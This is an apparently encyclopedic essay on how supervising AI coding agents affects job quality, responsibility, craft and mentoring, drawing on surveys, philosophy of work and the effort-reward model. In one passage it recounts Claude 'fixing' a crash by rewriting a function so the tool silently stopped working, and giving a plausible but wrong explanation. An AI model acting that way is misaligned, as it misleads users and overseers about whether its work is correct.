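# Supervising AI agents and the quality of knowledge work: responsibility, craft and mentoring

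## From doing the work to supervising agents

Agent supervision is the work of giving tasks to AI agents, watching them, approving their actions, and checking and correcting what they produce. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as files, browsers or code, with limited human input. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and leaves the rest to the person, an agent opens the files, makes the change, runs the program to see whether it works, and tries again if it doesn't. Agent supervision became ordinary work in software development during 2025 and 2026, and people disagree about whether it makes the job better or worse.

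An imaginary programmer at a payroll software company starts three agents, each on its own copy of the code. One is to fix a rounding error in overtime pay, another is to move the monthly reports onto a newer library, and the third is to write tests for the tax module. Ten minutes later, the overtime agent stops and asks for permission to run a command that deletes some temporary files. The programmer reads the command, decides that it is harmless and allows it. Then the reports agent asks whether to keep a column that no other part of the program seems to use. The programmer doesn't know, so messages someone in finance. Meanwhile, the third agent delivers four hundred lines of tests, all of which pass. The programmer reads them, finds two that would pass whatever the tax module did, explains the problem to the agent and sends it back to work.

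By five o'clock the three changes total about eleven hundred lines. The programmer has typed perhaps twenty of them and read most of the rest, some more closely than others. The programmer then approves the changes, and they go into the product. If overtime pay comes out wrong at the end of the month, colleagues will look up who approved the change and find the programmer's name.

Letting the agent delete the files and catching the two useless tests both took judgement, though neither produced any code. The first was an action approval, which is a person's decision to allow or refuse a step that an agent asks to take. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of 203 developers, treat pausing for such a decision as a typical part of the work. The second was verification, which means checking whether an agent's output is correct, complete and fit for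 use.

The programmer's position on the organisation chart has not changed. The programmer is a knowledge worker, someone who mainly produces or judges information, like a lawyer, analyst, writer or researcher. The programmer is also still what companies call an individual contributor, an employee who produces work directly and manages no staff. But "produces work directly" no longer describes the programmer's day well.

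### How common this is

The best-known figures come from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. In its 2025 survey, 31% of respondents used AI agents at work. *Agents on a leash* (Stack Overflow, 2026) reports that 59% did in a smaller follow-up survey of 1,100 respondents in late April 2026. Daily use grew proportionally faster, from 14% to 37%.

The size of that jump is less clear. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) points out that respondents to the annual survey choose to take part, and that Stack Overflow finds them mainly through its own website, blog and email list. In the April answers, the share of people who used no AI tools also rose, from 14% to 21%. That is hard to believe of programmers in general over that year, and it suggests that the two samples differ. Still, daily agent use more than doubled in a sample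 that also held more non-users, so the direction of the change is fairly safe even if the exact numbers aren't.

A much larger survey followed in October 2026, with about 30,900 responses. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 66% of AI users work with coding agents. That figure covers only people who already use AI, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier 31% and 59%. The survey is more useful for showing how people use AI day to day. About a third of daily users spend four hours or more a day with it. They mostly use it to generate code in areas they know (67%) and to find bugs (61%), and far less to deploy or run live systems (20%). So most of the supervising happens in areas where the supervisor is best placed to spot a mistake.

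The payroll programmer, who runs three agents at once, uses more than most people do. In the April survey, 69% of respondents worked with a single agent, 17% used several specialised ones, and 16% used several that overlapped or worked in coordination. Among those with several specialised agents, 85% used agents every day, compared with 54% of those with just one. Most respondents supervise the agents they use. Stack Overflow found that 63% rarely or never let an agent run entirely on its own, and that 60% block agents from changing a system without approval.

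There is less evidence outside software. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, surveyed 1,106 employed US adults in July 2026 and found that one in five delegate work to AI. It used a probability sample, picking respondents at random instead of waiting for volunteers, so its figure is more reliable than Stack Overflow's. The random error is about two percentage points either way, or somewhat more after weighting. However, delegating work to AI is probably a broader category than supervising an agent, since someone who asks a chatbot to draft a whole memo could reasonably say yes. One in five is therefore better read as an upper limit on the share of US workers who supervise agents than as an estimate of it.

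Gallup found that 44% of US employees in the technology industry used some form of AI daily in August 2026, compared with 29% in finance, 24% in professional services, and between 8% and 17% in the other seven industries. These figures cover all AI, including chatbots. Stack Overflow's April survey does report agent use by industry, with 36% of respondents in healthcare and 35% in government using agents daily, but its respondents in those industries are probably software developers rather than, for example, nurses.

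Most of the direct evidence on agent supervision comes from software work. Wu and colleagues surveyed developers, and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, studied its own engineers and researchers. Their findings may not hold for lawyers, who can't test a brief the way a programmer tests code, or take back a letter to a client the way a programmer can usually undo a bad change. Other occupations may follow software a year or two later, or they may develop differently.

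### What makes a job good

Job quality is how good a job is for the person doing it. Official bodies have been measuring it for decades. Eurofound, the European Union's agency for living and working conditions, has run its survey of working conditions since 1990. Eurofound's *Job quality* defines the idea as how far the features of a job support a worker's health and well-being and allow that worker to stay in work over time. It breaks this down into seven dimensions:

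- physical environment
- social environment
- working time
- work intensity
- skills and discretion
- prospects
- earnings

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses a coarser scheme. Its *Job quality* names three parts: earnings quality, labour market security and the working environment. The first two suit comparisons between countries better than comparisons between jobs. The OECD measures earnings quality by the level of pay and its spread across the workforce, and security by the risk of unemployment and the generosity of unemployment insurance. Neither would show a change in what one programmer does all day, so Eurofound's seven dimensions are more useful here.

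Agents hardly change the physical environment of someone who already sits at a desk, and any effect on working hours is indirect. Supervision could plausibly improve or worsen the other five dimensions. In Eurofound's *Trends in job quality*, work intensity covers tight deadlines, disruptive interruptions, and the number of things that set a worker's pace, such as the speed of an automatic system. The payroll programmer's morning included disruptive interruptions, and its pace depended partly on when each agent finished.

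Skills and discretion covers learning, training, the chance to use what one knows, and a say in how the work gets done. Among EU workers, 76% report opportunities to learn new things, but only 44% report enough opportunities to use their skills and knowledge. Supervising agents might give people more to learn but fewer chances to use their skills, because a programmer can read a lot of unfamiliar code in a week while writing almost none. Eurofound also found that since 2010 workers have lost some influence over work processes and some ability to apply their own ideas. The latest interviews took place in 2024, before agents were common, so agents can't be the cause. If supervising agents also reduces people's control over their work, it will add to this older trend.

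The social environment is largely the support people get from others. About 73% of EU employees say that colleagues support them always or most of the time. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) found that frequent AI users surveyed by Gallup in the US have so far mostly reported no change in collaboration or mental effort, though they spend less time searching and writing. The survey covered AI of every kind, and heavy agent users could differ, for example by asking an agent what they would otherwise ask a colleague. Prospects and earnings cover whether the job leads anywhere and what it pays.

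None of the seven dimensions is devoted to meaning, although Eurofound does ask workers about it. Its *European Working Conditions Survey 2024*, based on 36,644 face-to-face interviews in 35 countries, found that more than 80% of workers consider their work useful and have the feeling of work well done. The gap matters for agent supervision because people fear losing, among other things, the pleasure of exercising a craft and the satisfaction of helping a junior colleague get good at one. A worker could lose both and still score well on all seven dimensions. Job quality, as used below, therefore includes meaning.

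All of this is separate from employment (whether the job exists) and productivity (how much a worker produces in an hour), which get most of the attention in arguments about AI and work. Suppose the payroll programmer keeps the job and ships twice as much code in the same working hours. The agents may have taken over the dull parts, so that the programmer spends the day on design problems. Or the programmer may read machine-written code all day for the same salary, slowly get worse at writing it, and answer for twice as many possible mistakes. The employment and productivity figures would be the same in both cases.

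Survey answers show the same gap. In an OECD survey that predates agents, four in five of the manufacturing and finance workers who used AI said it improved their performance, and three in five said it increased their enjoyment of work. So at least one in five reported performing better without enjoying the work more. In the annual survey of programmers by Stack Overflow (2026), 62% of respondents had a favourable view of using AI tools at work, but only 22% said they were happy at work and 33% said they were not. Layoffs and a poor hiring market could account for much of that unhappiness, but a favourable view of the tools is still weak evidence that someone has a good job.

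In *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, Jones (2026) reports from another Gallup poll that US employees who use AI at work are more likely to hold good jobs already. Simply comparing them with employees who don't use AI would therefore make AI look good for job quality even if it had no effect. Following the same workers over time, or assigning the tools at random, gives much better evidence.

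### What a human manager has

People often describe agent supervision as a kind of management. Prashanth Chandrasekar, the chief executive of Stack Overflow, says that with AI "every individual becomes almost a manager of agents", a remark that Stack Overflow prints alongside its survey results. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) has a similar picture, in which agents take on more of the execution while people direct the work, make the calls and "own the outcomes". Microsoft sells agents and has a reason to make this sound like a promotion. Whether it is one depends on what managers get in return for owning outcomes. Normally they have most of the following:

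- Authority over staff. A manager decides who does what, has a say in hiring, judges people's work, and can reward it or, in the end, dismiss someone.
- Higher pay than the people on the team.
- A title, which colleagues and future employers recognise.
- A career path, from a small team to a larger one and then perhaps to a department.
- A part in other people's growth. A manager teaches, corrects, puts people forward for promotion, and sees some of them become good at the job.

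Many managers have only a little of this. A team leader may earn barely more than the team and have no power to dismiss anyone. Some managers also do little for the people they manage. Eurofound reports that about 65% of EU employees say their manager supports them always or most of the time, while 16% say this happens rarely or never. The fair comparison for someone who supervises agents is with an ordinary manager, who has some of these things in moderate amounts.

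Supervising agents gives the payroll programmer something like authority, because they can set a task, refuse a command, stop a run and throw the result away. They will get higher pay, a title and a career path only if the employer grants them. The programmer also had no junior colleague that day whose growth they could support.

People disagree about the second half of the question. Some think the missing items are what make a manager's responsibility bearable, so a worker who takes on the responsibility without them has a worse job than before. Others point out that many programmers never wanted staff and would happily get as much done as a team without the appraisals and meetings. Still others reject the comparison because they see an agent as a tool, and say professionals have always been responsible for what they make with their tools. A person could also think that pay should follow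 responsibility but not care about the title.

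## The case that workers get a manager's burdens without the rewards

The case against agent supervision often starts as a complaint about an unfair trade. In the essay *AI is making me a micromanager*, a software engineer who already manages two people, and doesn't enjoy it, objects to having to manage a computer as well. Someone has to cut the work into small tasks for the AI and then second-guess whatever comes back, which leaves that person with "the highest risk and lowest reward part of the job". In full, and put as strongly as its supporters would want, the argument goes like this:

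1. The worker answers for the agent's errors. Nobody can discipline an agent or sue it, so when overtime pay comes out wrong, the blame lands on whoever approved the change.
2. The worker has less control over the work than when doing it. A programmer who writes a function makes every choice in it. A programmer who reads an agent's function meets those choices afterwards, in a hurry, and overlooks some of them.
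3. Pay and title do not rise to match. The employer gets the output of a small team for the salary of one individual contributor.
4. The hands-on practice that made the job satisfying shrinks. People become programmers or writers because they like programming or writing, and checking an agent's attempt is a poor substitute.
5. The agent does not repay guidance as a person does. A junior colleague who gets an hour of patient explanation may become good at the job, remember who helped, and still be a friend twenty years later. After the same hour, an agent produces a corrected file.
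6. So the job is worse, even if output rises.

People can accept parts of this argument without the rest. The engineer who wrote the essay says nothing about pay and dislikes mentoring people too, so the fifth premise describes no loss for them. The engineer had also mostly avoided AI at work until then, so the essay is partly a prediction. Another essay, *Everyone Becomes Middle Management*, puts more weight on craft and on the guidance wasted when each session with an agent starts fresh and the person has to manage it all over again. Its author drafted it with Claude and describes having to manage the drafting too.

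Supporters of agents often accept that supervising them brings a manager's responsibility. An article in Fortune (2025) tells managers that they will soon lead a team of AIs and that "you'll be accountable for their work". Those readers already earn a manager's salary, but critics complain that individual contributors are now told the same thing without getting one.

### Facts and judgements of value

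The premises about blame, control and pay are factual claims that one could check by looking at who gets reprimanded after a failure, how many of an agent's mistakes a reviewer catches, and what happened to salaries. Whether the worker *should* answer for the agent is a question of values, but the premise about blame doesn't depend on it.

The premise about craft practice mixes three claims. The first is that people spend less time on hands-on work, a fact that a time log could show. The second is that hands-on work was what made the job satisfying, which is true of some programmers and false of others. The third is a value judgement that losing this work makes the job worse, even for someone who has stopped missing it. The premise about guidance is similarly mixed. Agents don't form lasting friendships with the people who correct them, but whether that counts as a loss depends on what someone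 wants from work. The conclusion is also a value judgement, because it weighs several losses against whatever the worker gains.

Programmers report the experiences that the factual premises describe. In *Technostress in the Age of AI*, de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026) asked 121 software professionals about difficulties with AI, and 22 described losing ownership or control of technical work while remaining responsible for it. One said of AI-written code that "you have way less control over it". Another said bosses were assigning more work with less time to do it because they assumed AI makes everything faster. The researchers asked specifically for bad experiences, so the answers show that the complaint is real but are weak evidence of how common it is. Some respondents had no complaints, and a few said AI had made their work easier.

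Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026), in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, interviewed 21 people at a large Danish software company one year after it began adopting AI. They found anxiety about accountability, a disrupted sense of being a craftsperson and a loss of meaning, but little opposition to AI itself, so dislike of AI does not explain the complaint. The company had pushed adoption hard, with "AI ambassadors" and a scale on which staff rated their own use. Alami and colleagues think this pressure made these problems worse, so some of the unhappiness may come from how the company introduced the tools.

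### Blame without control, and without credit

Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone connects the premises about blame and control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that people can protect machines in a similar way. A person becomes a moral crumple zone when they take the blame for an automated system over which they had little control, which protects the system's reputation at their expense.

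Elish's first case is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the reactor's water supply. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but then a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Backup water couldn't get through because someone had left another set of valves closed after a routine test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed their position. The operators also had no direct reading of the water level around the core, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

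Newspapers blamed human error. The presidential commission partly agreed. It found problems throughout the plant but wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes, but argues that other people had at least as much control over what happened. The plant's managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running, and the control room's designers had left out readings the operators needed.

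The payroll programmer in the earlier example could end up in a similar position. Suppose the programmer approved an overtime fix with an error about seven hundred lines into the day's eleven hundred. The employer may have set a workload that assumes three agents and no second reviewer, and the company that makes the agent decided how it summarises its changes. Elish's term applies if no one could have read everything carefully enough by five o'clock, but not if the programmer had time to read the change properly and didn't bother, in which case the blame is fair. Programmers can usually refuse to approve a change until the next day, which gives them an advantage over the operators at Three Mile Island, who were dealing with alarms in the middle of the night. Evidence is needed to establish how much control programmers really have.

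*Generative AI Entails a Credit-Blame Asymmetry* (2023), co-written by the legal philosopher John Danaher, argues that AI makes credit harder to earn but leaves blame as easy to attract as before. A person normally has to put in effort, show talent or make a sacrifice to deserve credit for a good result, whereas carelessness is enough to deserve blame for a bad one. AI reduces the effort and talent that a good result requires, but a person can be as careless with it as without it.

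Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, tested this on 1,802 people in the US, the UK, China and Singapore. Participants read about Robin, who publishes a blog post after quickly skimming it. In some versions Robin wrote the post by hand, and in others a standard large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) produced it. The post turned out to be either very useful or full of harmful disinformation, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how much credit or blame Robin deserved. Using the standard model lowered Robin's credit by about 25 points in the US, 19 in the UK and 12 in China. Blame didn't change significantly in the US or China, and in the UK it went *up* by about 11 points. (A programming error spoiled the comparison in Singapore.)

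That is good evidence that ordinary people judge AI-assisted work in this lopsided way, at least when the person only skims the result, as Robin did. The payroll programmer read most of the code and caught two useless tests, and people might give more credit for that. An employer might also care less about effort than the participants did and reward whoever ships the most. Nor does using AI always reduce credit by the same amount. In another version of the story, the model had learned from Robin's own earlier writing, and Robin got nearly as much credit as for writing by hand.

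### What people lose when they stop making things

The credit that other people give is different from the sense of having achieved something. Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, argue that achievement is a large part of what makes work meaningful, and that automation leaves workers with less of it. They judge an achievement by four things:

- how valuable the result is
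- how far the person brought it about, other than by luck
- what it cost the person in effort, time or training
- how freely the person took it on

Automation can weaken the first three. A worker who only maintains the machines plays a supporting role. A worker who follows a machine's instructions, such as someone walking a warehouse route planned by an algorithm, no longer gets to be creative. In both cases the firm still produces valuable things, but the worker can take less credit for them, a difference called the achievement gap.

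The theory supports the pessimists less than it first appears to, because Danaher and Nyholm make "one major exception" for supervision. People who plan the work and direct the machine still play a large part in the result. But Danaher and Nyholm also warn that automation usually makes work less demanding for the person, whatever their role. Their second warning comes from AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its designers built it and supervised its use, but they could hardly take credit for its particular winning moves, because it worked out its own strategies, some of which surprised them.

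The second warning applies quite well to coding agents. The payroll programmer decided that the rounding error needed fixing, but the agent may have found the cause and chosen the remedy. Catching the two bad tests, though, was the programmer's own achievement. When the reports agent asked about an unused column and the programmer messaged finance, it was briefly unclear who was directing whom. A day of supervision can include all of these, so we can't tell how much achievement is left to workers just from calling them supervisors.

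Other philosophers have questioned the theory itself. *Workplace automation without achievement gaps* accepts that automation threatens meaningful work but argues that talk of gaps rests on conceptual ambiguities. Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, separates a weak claim, that automation may open some achievement gaps, from a strong one, that it may reduce the possibilities for achievement on balance. The argument about agent supervision depends on something like the strong claim. If an agent takes over writing a module and so leaves the worker room to design a whole system, that opens an achievement gap but may not reduce the possibilities for achievement overall.

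Two older books explain why someone might not accept that exchange. In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre imagines teaching chess to a child who doesn't care about the game, by paying in sweets. As long as the child plays only for sweets, cheating makes sense. But the child may come to enjoy what chess itself offers, such as a particular kind of analysis and imagination, and cheating would then defeat the purpose. MacIntyre calls sweets, money and status external goods because there are many other ways to get them. He calls the pleasures of playing well internal goods because people can get them only by playing chess or something like it, and only people with that experience can judge them properly. In these terms, the premise about pay concerns external goods, and the premise about craft practice concerns internal ones, which a pay rise can't replace.

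MacIntyre's own examples can also support the other side. In *After Virtue*, architecture and farming count as practices, but bricklaying and planting turnips don't. If typing out code is like bricklaying, then programmers keep the practice when agents take over the typing.

In *The Craftsman* (2008), the sociologist Richard Sennett describes craftsmanship as wanting to do a job well for its own sake, and argues that making and thinking improve each other. Architects who redraw a site by hand, for example, come to know it in a way they may not if a computer redraws it. Sennett also counts the programmers of the Linux operating system as craftspeople, so the idea isn't limited to manual trades. *Everyone Becomes Middle Management* makes the same point with a potter who directs an AI and never touches the clay, and who therefore loses the skill and some of the judgement that came from it. *You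 Shall Not Pass!* (2026), a study of where developers want to limit AI's autonomy, likewise argues that people build judgement by doing the work, including the entry-level work that looks easiest to hand over. If that is right, even people who enjoy supervising have reason to worry, because practising the craft is part of what makes them competent to check the work.

Some evidence from outside software suggests that AI could affect the parts of work people like. Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, had 202 US workers rate tasks from their own occupations and used a language model to extend the ratings to about 10,000 tasks. Tasks that AI could plausibly do or speed up scored higher for creativity, happiness and freedom than tasks it probably couldn't. Of the seven differences they found, all but the one for creativity held up when they used only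 the human ratings. The study used patents to estimate which tasks AI *could* affect, so it doesn't show that anyone has lost these tasks yet.

### Effort and reward as a ratio

The complaint about an unfair trade has a standard measure in research on stress at work. Johannes Siegrist, a medical sociologist, proposed the model of effort-reward imbalance in 1996. People who do something costly for others expect a fair return. If they keep getting less than that, the model predicts anger and stress and, over the years, damage to their health. Uniklinik Düsseldorf's *The ERI Model* (2022), a guide from the institute that Siegrist used to direct, lists the returns as pay, esteem, and promotion or job security. The measure is a ratio:

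effort-reward ratio = E / (R × c)

E is the total score on the effort questions, and R is the total on the reward questions. The short form of the questionnaire has three effort questions, about time pressure, interruptions and growing demands. It has seven reward questions: two about respect, two about promotion, and one each about pay, job security and unwelcome changes at work. People answer each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), with the scoring reversed for negative statements such as "my job security is poor". R would normally be much larger than E because it covers more questions. The correction factor c removes that effect and is the number of effort questions divided by the number of reward questions, here 3/7. The result is the same as dividing a person's average effort answer by their average reward answer.

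Suppose the payroll programmer, before using agents, scores 3 on every question. Effort is then 9 and reward is 21, so the ratio is 9 / (21 × 3/7) = 1.0. With three agents running, the programmer strongly agrees that there are many interruptions, which raises effort to 10. The programmer also no longer thinks that pay and promotion prospects are adequate for the work, and reports an unwelcome change in the job. These three answers each drop by a point, so reward falls to 18. In a third case, the employer gives the programmer a manager's pay, prospects and standing, and four of the reward answers rise to 4. These numbers are invented, but the real measure uses the same arithmetic.

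| Case | Effort (3–12) | Reward (7–28) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 9 | 21 | 1.0 |
| With agents, no new rewards | 10 | 18 | about 1.3 |
| With agents and a manager's rewards | 10 | 25 | about 0.93 |

The programmer's salary stays the same in the second case, but the reward score falls. The extra effort alone would have raised the ratio only to about 1.1, and the lower reward score accounts for the rest of the increase. Three of the seven reward questions start with "Considering all my efforts and achievements", so the same salary can score worse once the job has become harder. This fits the premise about pay well, since the complaint is that pay hasn't risen to match the harder job. In the third case, the manager's rewards outweigh the extra effort, leaving the programmer slightly better off than before.

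Siegrist, Li and Montano (2014), in *Psychometric properties of the Effort-Reward Imbalance Questionnaire*, warn that an effort-reward ratio of 1.0 is not a clinically validated threshold. They recommend using the whole range of scores, or comparing people in different quarters of the range. A move from 1.0 to 1.3 means more effort for each unit of reward, but it is not enough to tell whether anyone will get ill.

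The ratio also misses most of the argument. The long form of the questionnaire asks whether people have a lot of responsibility, but the short form doesn't, so a study that uses the short form can't test the first premise. Control belongs to a separate model, which compares a job's demands with how much say the worker has. According to Uniklinik Düsseldorf, the two models predict stress-related illness independently and about equally well, so a study of agent supervision should use both. Neither form of the questionnaire asks about craft practice or helping a colleague improve, and the rewards it counts are nearly all external goods in MacIntyre's sense. A programmer who spends the day building things could get the same score as one who spends it approving them, and a large enough pay rise would make the measured problem disappear even if the second programmer hated the work.

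### If only some of the premises hold

Most of the argument's numbered premises describe separate losses, so it would mostly still hold if one of them were false. For example, a programmer who no longer writes code has lost that part of the job, even if the new role comes with a large pay rise.

Blame and reduced control matter much more together than separately. Programmers answered for errors in their code long before agents existed, so blame alone is nothing new, and less control is tolerable if nobody blames the worker for the result. Workers are in a moral crumple zone when they have less control over the result but still get the blame for it. Higher pay might make this acceptable, just as people accept dangerous work for extra money, but it wouldn't make the blame any fairer.

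It is also unclear what the job is supposed to be worse than. The premises about control and craft practice compare it with the same person's job before agents, but those about pay and guidance compare it with a manager's job, which the payroll programmer never had. The pay premise shows that the programmer's own job got worse only if effort or responsibility increased for the same salary. If neither did, it may still be unfair that the employer keeps all the gains, but the job itself could be as good as before. The guidance premise shows that the job got worse only if agents displaced someone the programmer would otherwise have taught. The programmer has lost some of the rewards of mentoring, such as gratitude, if the employer bought three agents instead of hiring a graduate, but not if it would never have hired one.

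The version of the argument that should worry the most people therefore combines blame, control and pay, because hardly anyone wants to answer, without extra pay, for things they can't control. The craft premise can support the conclusion on its own, but only for people who valued the hands-on work. For someone who always found coding tedious, it is a reason to think the job has improved. The premise about guidance is the weakest of the five reasons to think the job has got worse, though it may be a strong reason not to call the job management.

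Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. The premises list losses, and the only gain the argument allows for ("even if output rises") mostly benefits the employer. Workers may gain in other ways. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026) asked 331 Microsoft developers what AI now lets them do that they couldn't do before, and 37% of the answers described work that had previously been out of reach or impractical. The researchers also warn that developers could become "hollow orchestrators", who approve work they can no longer judge and lose the identity and meaning they once drew from it. But on the other possible path they describe, developers' judgement grows along with the AI's skill. The argument therefore also needs the premise that, for most workers, gains of this kind don't make up for the losses.

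## The case that supervising agents is better work

Optimists about agent supervision think the gains make up for the losses, and that many of the gains go to the worker. Agents take over the tedious steps, so one person can attempt work that used to need a team, sometimes in a field they never trained in. That person spends less of the day working out how to build something and more working out what to build and who needs it. Directing work, which people used to do only after a promotion, also becomes part of everyone's job.

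### What the worker gains

Moving the payroll company's monthly reports to a newer library means making the same small edit in dozens of places, which few people became programmers to do. In an October 2025 newsletter, Simpson reports repeatedly hearing the word "joy" from experienced developers who try agents. Simpson thinks this is because they lose this kind of drudgery and keep the design decisions and problem-solving.

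Supervising agents can help people do work far outside their speciality. In One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower*, a University of Pennsylvania teacher describes a class that had four days to create a start-up using coding agents and chatbots. Most of the students were on an executive MBA course while working as doctors, managers or company leaders, and few had written code. Most of their prototypes had a core feature that worked, and the teacher estimates that they got about ten times further than students used to get in a semester. That is one person's estimate with no comparison group, and four exciting days are not much like a regular job. Still, the teacher has taught the subject for fifteen years, and most of these students could not have built the prototypes themselves.

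Many optimists add that individual contributors are now managers without the title. On this view, a manager's job was always to get results for the business, and looking after staff was only a means to that. Someone who gets results through agents is therefore doing a manager's work, and is learning skills that people used to learn only by managing a team.

One of these skills is multitasking. Employers used to encourage programmers to concentrate on one thing because that produced good code. The payroll programmer running three agents has to keep three jobs in mind. An engineering manager in LeadDev's *Demand for engineering managers is surging in the agentic coding era* (2026) finds it natural to start something and come back when a notification arrives. People who miss long stretches of concentration can keep one hard problem for themselves and give agents only side jobs that can wait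 half an hour.

Supervising agents also lets programmers practise giving feedback. Explaining to an agent why two tests are useless takes much the same clarity as explaining it to a colleague, but the agent doesn't get upset, even when told for the fourth time.

Programmers also take more responsibility for what the product does for its users. Kilo, a start-up that makes coding agents, has no product managers. LeadDev reports that its engineers act as "mini CEOs", who decide what to build as well as getting it built. cate.blog's *What do managers even do now?* describes a smaller step in the same direction, from thinking about a single bug to thinking about the class of bugs. After fixing the overtime error, the payroll programmer would ask why the company's tests let rounding errors through, and have an agent add a check to every pay calculation. Programmers could always do this, but they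 often had no time.

### Whether craft can move

None of these gains answers the critics' premise about craft practice, because someone who loved writing code may not care how much more they can now produce. Optimists reply that the craft moves to other parts of the work. In *Dream Machine*, a book about film, games, music and other creative industries, Woodbridge and O'Hare (2026) argue that it moves into choosing, briefing and judging. They call the person who does this an orchestrator, who decides what the work is for, divides it between people and agents, briefs the agents, judges what comes back and fits the pieces together. They acknowledge that all of this is "deciding" rather than making.

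They think deciding is hard enough to be a craft. An agent tends to produce the average of what it learned from, and it can produce ten versions in ninety seconds. All ten may look acceptable, and the orchestrator has to see which, if any, is good. One of their examples is Andrii Daniels, who made a Christmas film clip on a laptop in a Ukrainian bomb shelter in December 2025. Daniels didn't draw, animate or voice any of it, but decided what it should be and when it was good enough.

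This is convincing for film, where directors have always practised a craft without doing most of the making. It is less convincing for payroll software. There are many good ways to shoot a scene, but the law and the employment contract largely determine someone's overtime pay. A programmer reviewing payroll code is mostly looking for errors, and so has less room for taste. Programmers can use their taste more when they design a system. Chris Lattner, who created the Swift programming language, reviewed a compiler that a team of Claude agents had built. According to Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner concluded that agents automate implementation, which makes design and stewardship more important.

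Woodbridge and O'Hare also tell readers to "stay in the work", because a director who never picks up a camera is likely to lose the skill that makes their judgement valuable. Woodbridge gives this warning despite having good reason to like these tools, as the head of a studio of about fifty people that uses them. In giving it, Woodbridge and O'Hare accept the critics' point that good judgement depends on continuing to make things.

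### The analogy with programming languages

Programmers have been through a similar change. Until the mid-1950s, nearly all of them wrote machine code or assembly language, which spell out a computer's individual operations. John Backus then led the IBM team that created FORTRAN, an early high-level language. Programmers could write something close to ordinary algebra, and a program called a compiler translated it into machine instructions.

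Backus (1976), in *Programming in America in the 1950s*, remembers early programming as "really fun", largely because the machines were absurdly difficult to use. One machine read its intermediate results from a long loop of paper tape. During one job, an error kept appearing and disappearing until someone found that the tape was twisted like a Möbius strip, so the machine read every number backwards on every second pass. Programmers who had mastered such machines came to see themselves as a "priesthood", and most of them scorned the idea that a compiler could do their job.

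*The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (Backus, 1981) says the FORTRAN team wanted to remove the bookkeeping from programming and let scientists and engineers write their own programs. But the "priesthood" of early programmers did lose something. Backus thought that by 1976 programmers were often under pressure from bosses who knew exactly how long a program should take, and that much of their productivity depended on finding things in a six-inch-thick manual.

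Dash (2026), in *Coding agents as the new compilers*, expects people to learn to trust agents' code and stop checking it, as some older programmers did with the assembly code from their compilers. Dash admits that people who write elegant code will have some grieving to do, but says they may also reconnect with the reasons they first wanted to make software.

The analogy is weakest on checking. A compiler has to preserve the meaning of the program it translates, and programmers rarely need to read the result, but an agent's work comes with no such guarantee. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) describes a case where the security company's tool for detecting copied code crashed on a user's files. The user asked Claude for help, and Claude attributed the crash to a complicated function and rewrote it. The tool stopped crashing, but it also stopped finding anything. The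 real cause was that the user's computer couldn't distinguish two files whose names differed only in capitalization. Claude's explanation looked plausible even to the engineer who had written the function.

That was a 2025 model, and newer ones make fewer mistakes. All the major compilers have bugs too, as Eline (2026) points out in *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy*. But Eline argues that engineers can find the faulty line in a compiler, fix it and add a test that stops the bug from coming back, whereas nobody can do this with the billions of numbers inside a language model. Another complaint is that a model may give different code each time. Haldar responds in *But LLMs are not deterministic!* that engineers routinely combine unreliable parts. That is fair, but those engineers also build in ways to catch failures, and in most software teams today one of those ways is a person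 reading the code.

Better models would not remove a separate problem, which Keles explains with a request for a note-taking app. A huge number of different programs would satisfy that request. Even an agent that never made an error would have to pick one, and the user might not notice for weeks that it had picked the wrong way to handle deleted notes. Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, express the cost of avoiding this as a formula:

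length of the description in English ≥ σ + Δ

Here σ (sigma) is the amount of information needed to specify an acceptable result, and Δ (delta) is the extra length needed to describe a specialised subject in a general-purpose language. A program has to spell everything out, so its length doesn't depend on σ. English is therefore shorter when many results would do, as with a cheerful logo. Code is shorter once the requirements are strict enough, provided the programming language isn't too wordy. Overtime rules, with their thresholds and exceptions, are much closer to the strict end. An agent that reads the existing code and asks good questions may need less spelled out, but someone still has to know the answers.

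*Djinnlang* (Henniger, Chong and Amin, 2026) shows what it would take to make the analogy hold. In this system, the programmer writes only a formal specification. To ask for the largest number in a list, the programmer states that the result is in the list and that no number in the list is bigger. A language model writes the program and proves that it meets the specification. The model must also prove that the specification allows only one answer for each input. If the programmer forgot the second condition, any number in the list would satisfy the specification, so this proof would fail and the system would reject the specification. Conventional software checks all the proofs, so programmers almost never need to read the model's code.

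The programmer can still specify the wrong thing, and the program's speed still depends on the model. But in this version of the future, the programmer spends much less time checking the model's work and goes back to writing something exact, which is closer to traditional programming than to managing.

### Will the drawbacks pass?

Many optimists think the checking and interruptions are temporary because agents will make fewer mistakes and ask fewer questions as they improve. Some teams already work as if this had happened. Willison (2026) quotes the rules of a team at the software company StrongDM, which forbid humans to write or review code. The team's agents work from specifications and test scenarios.

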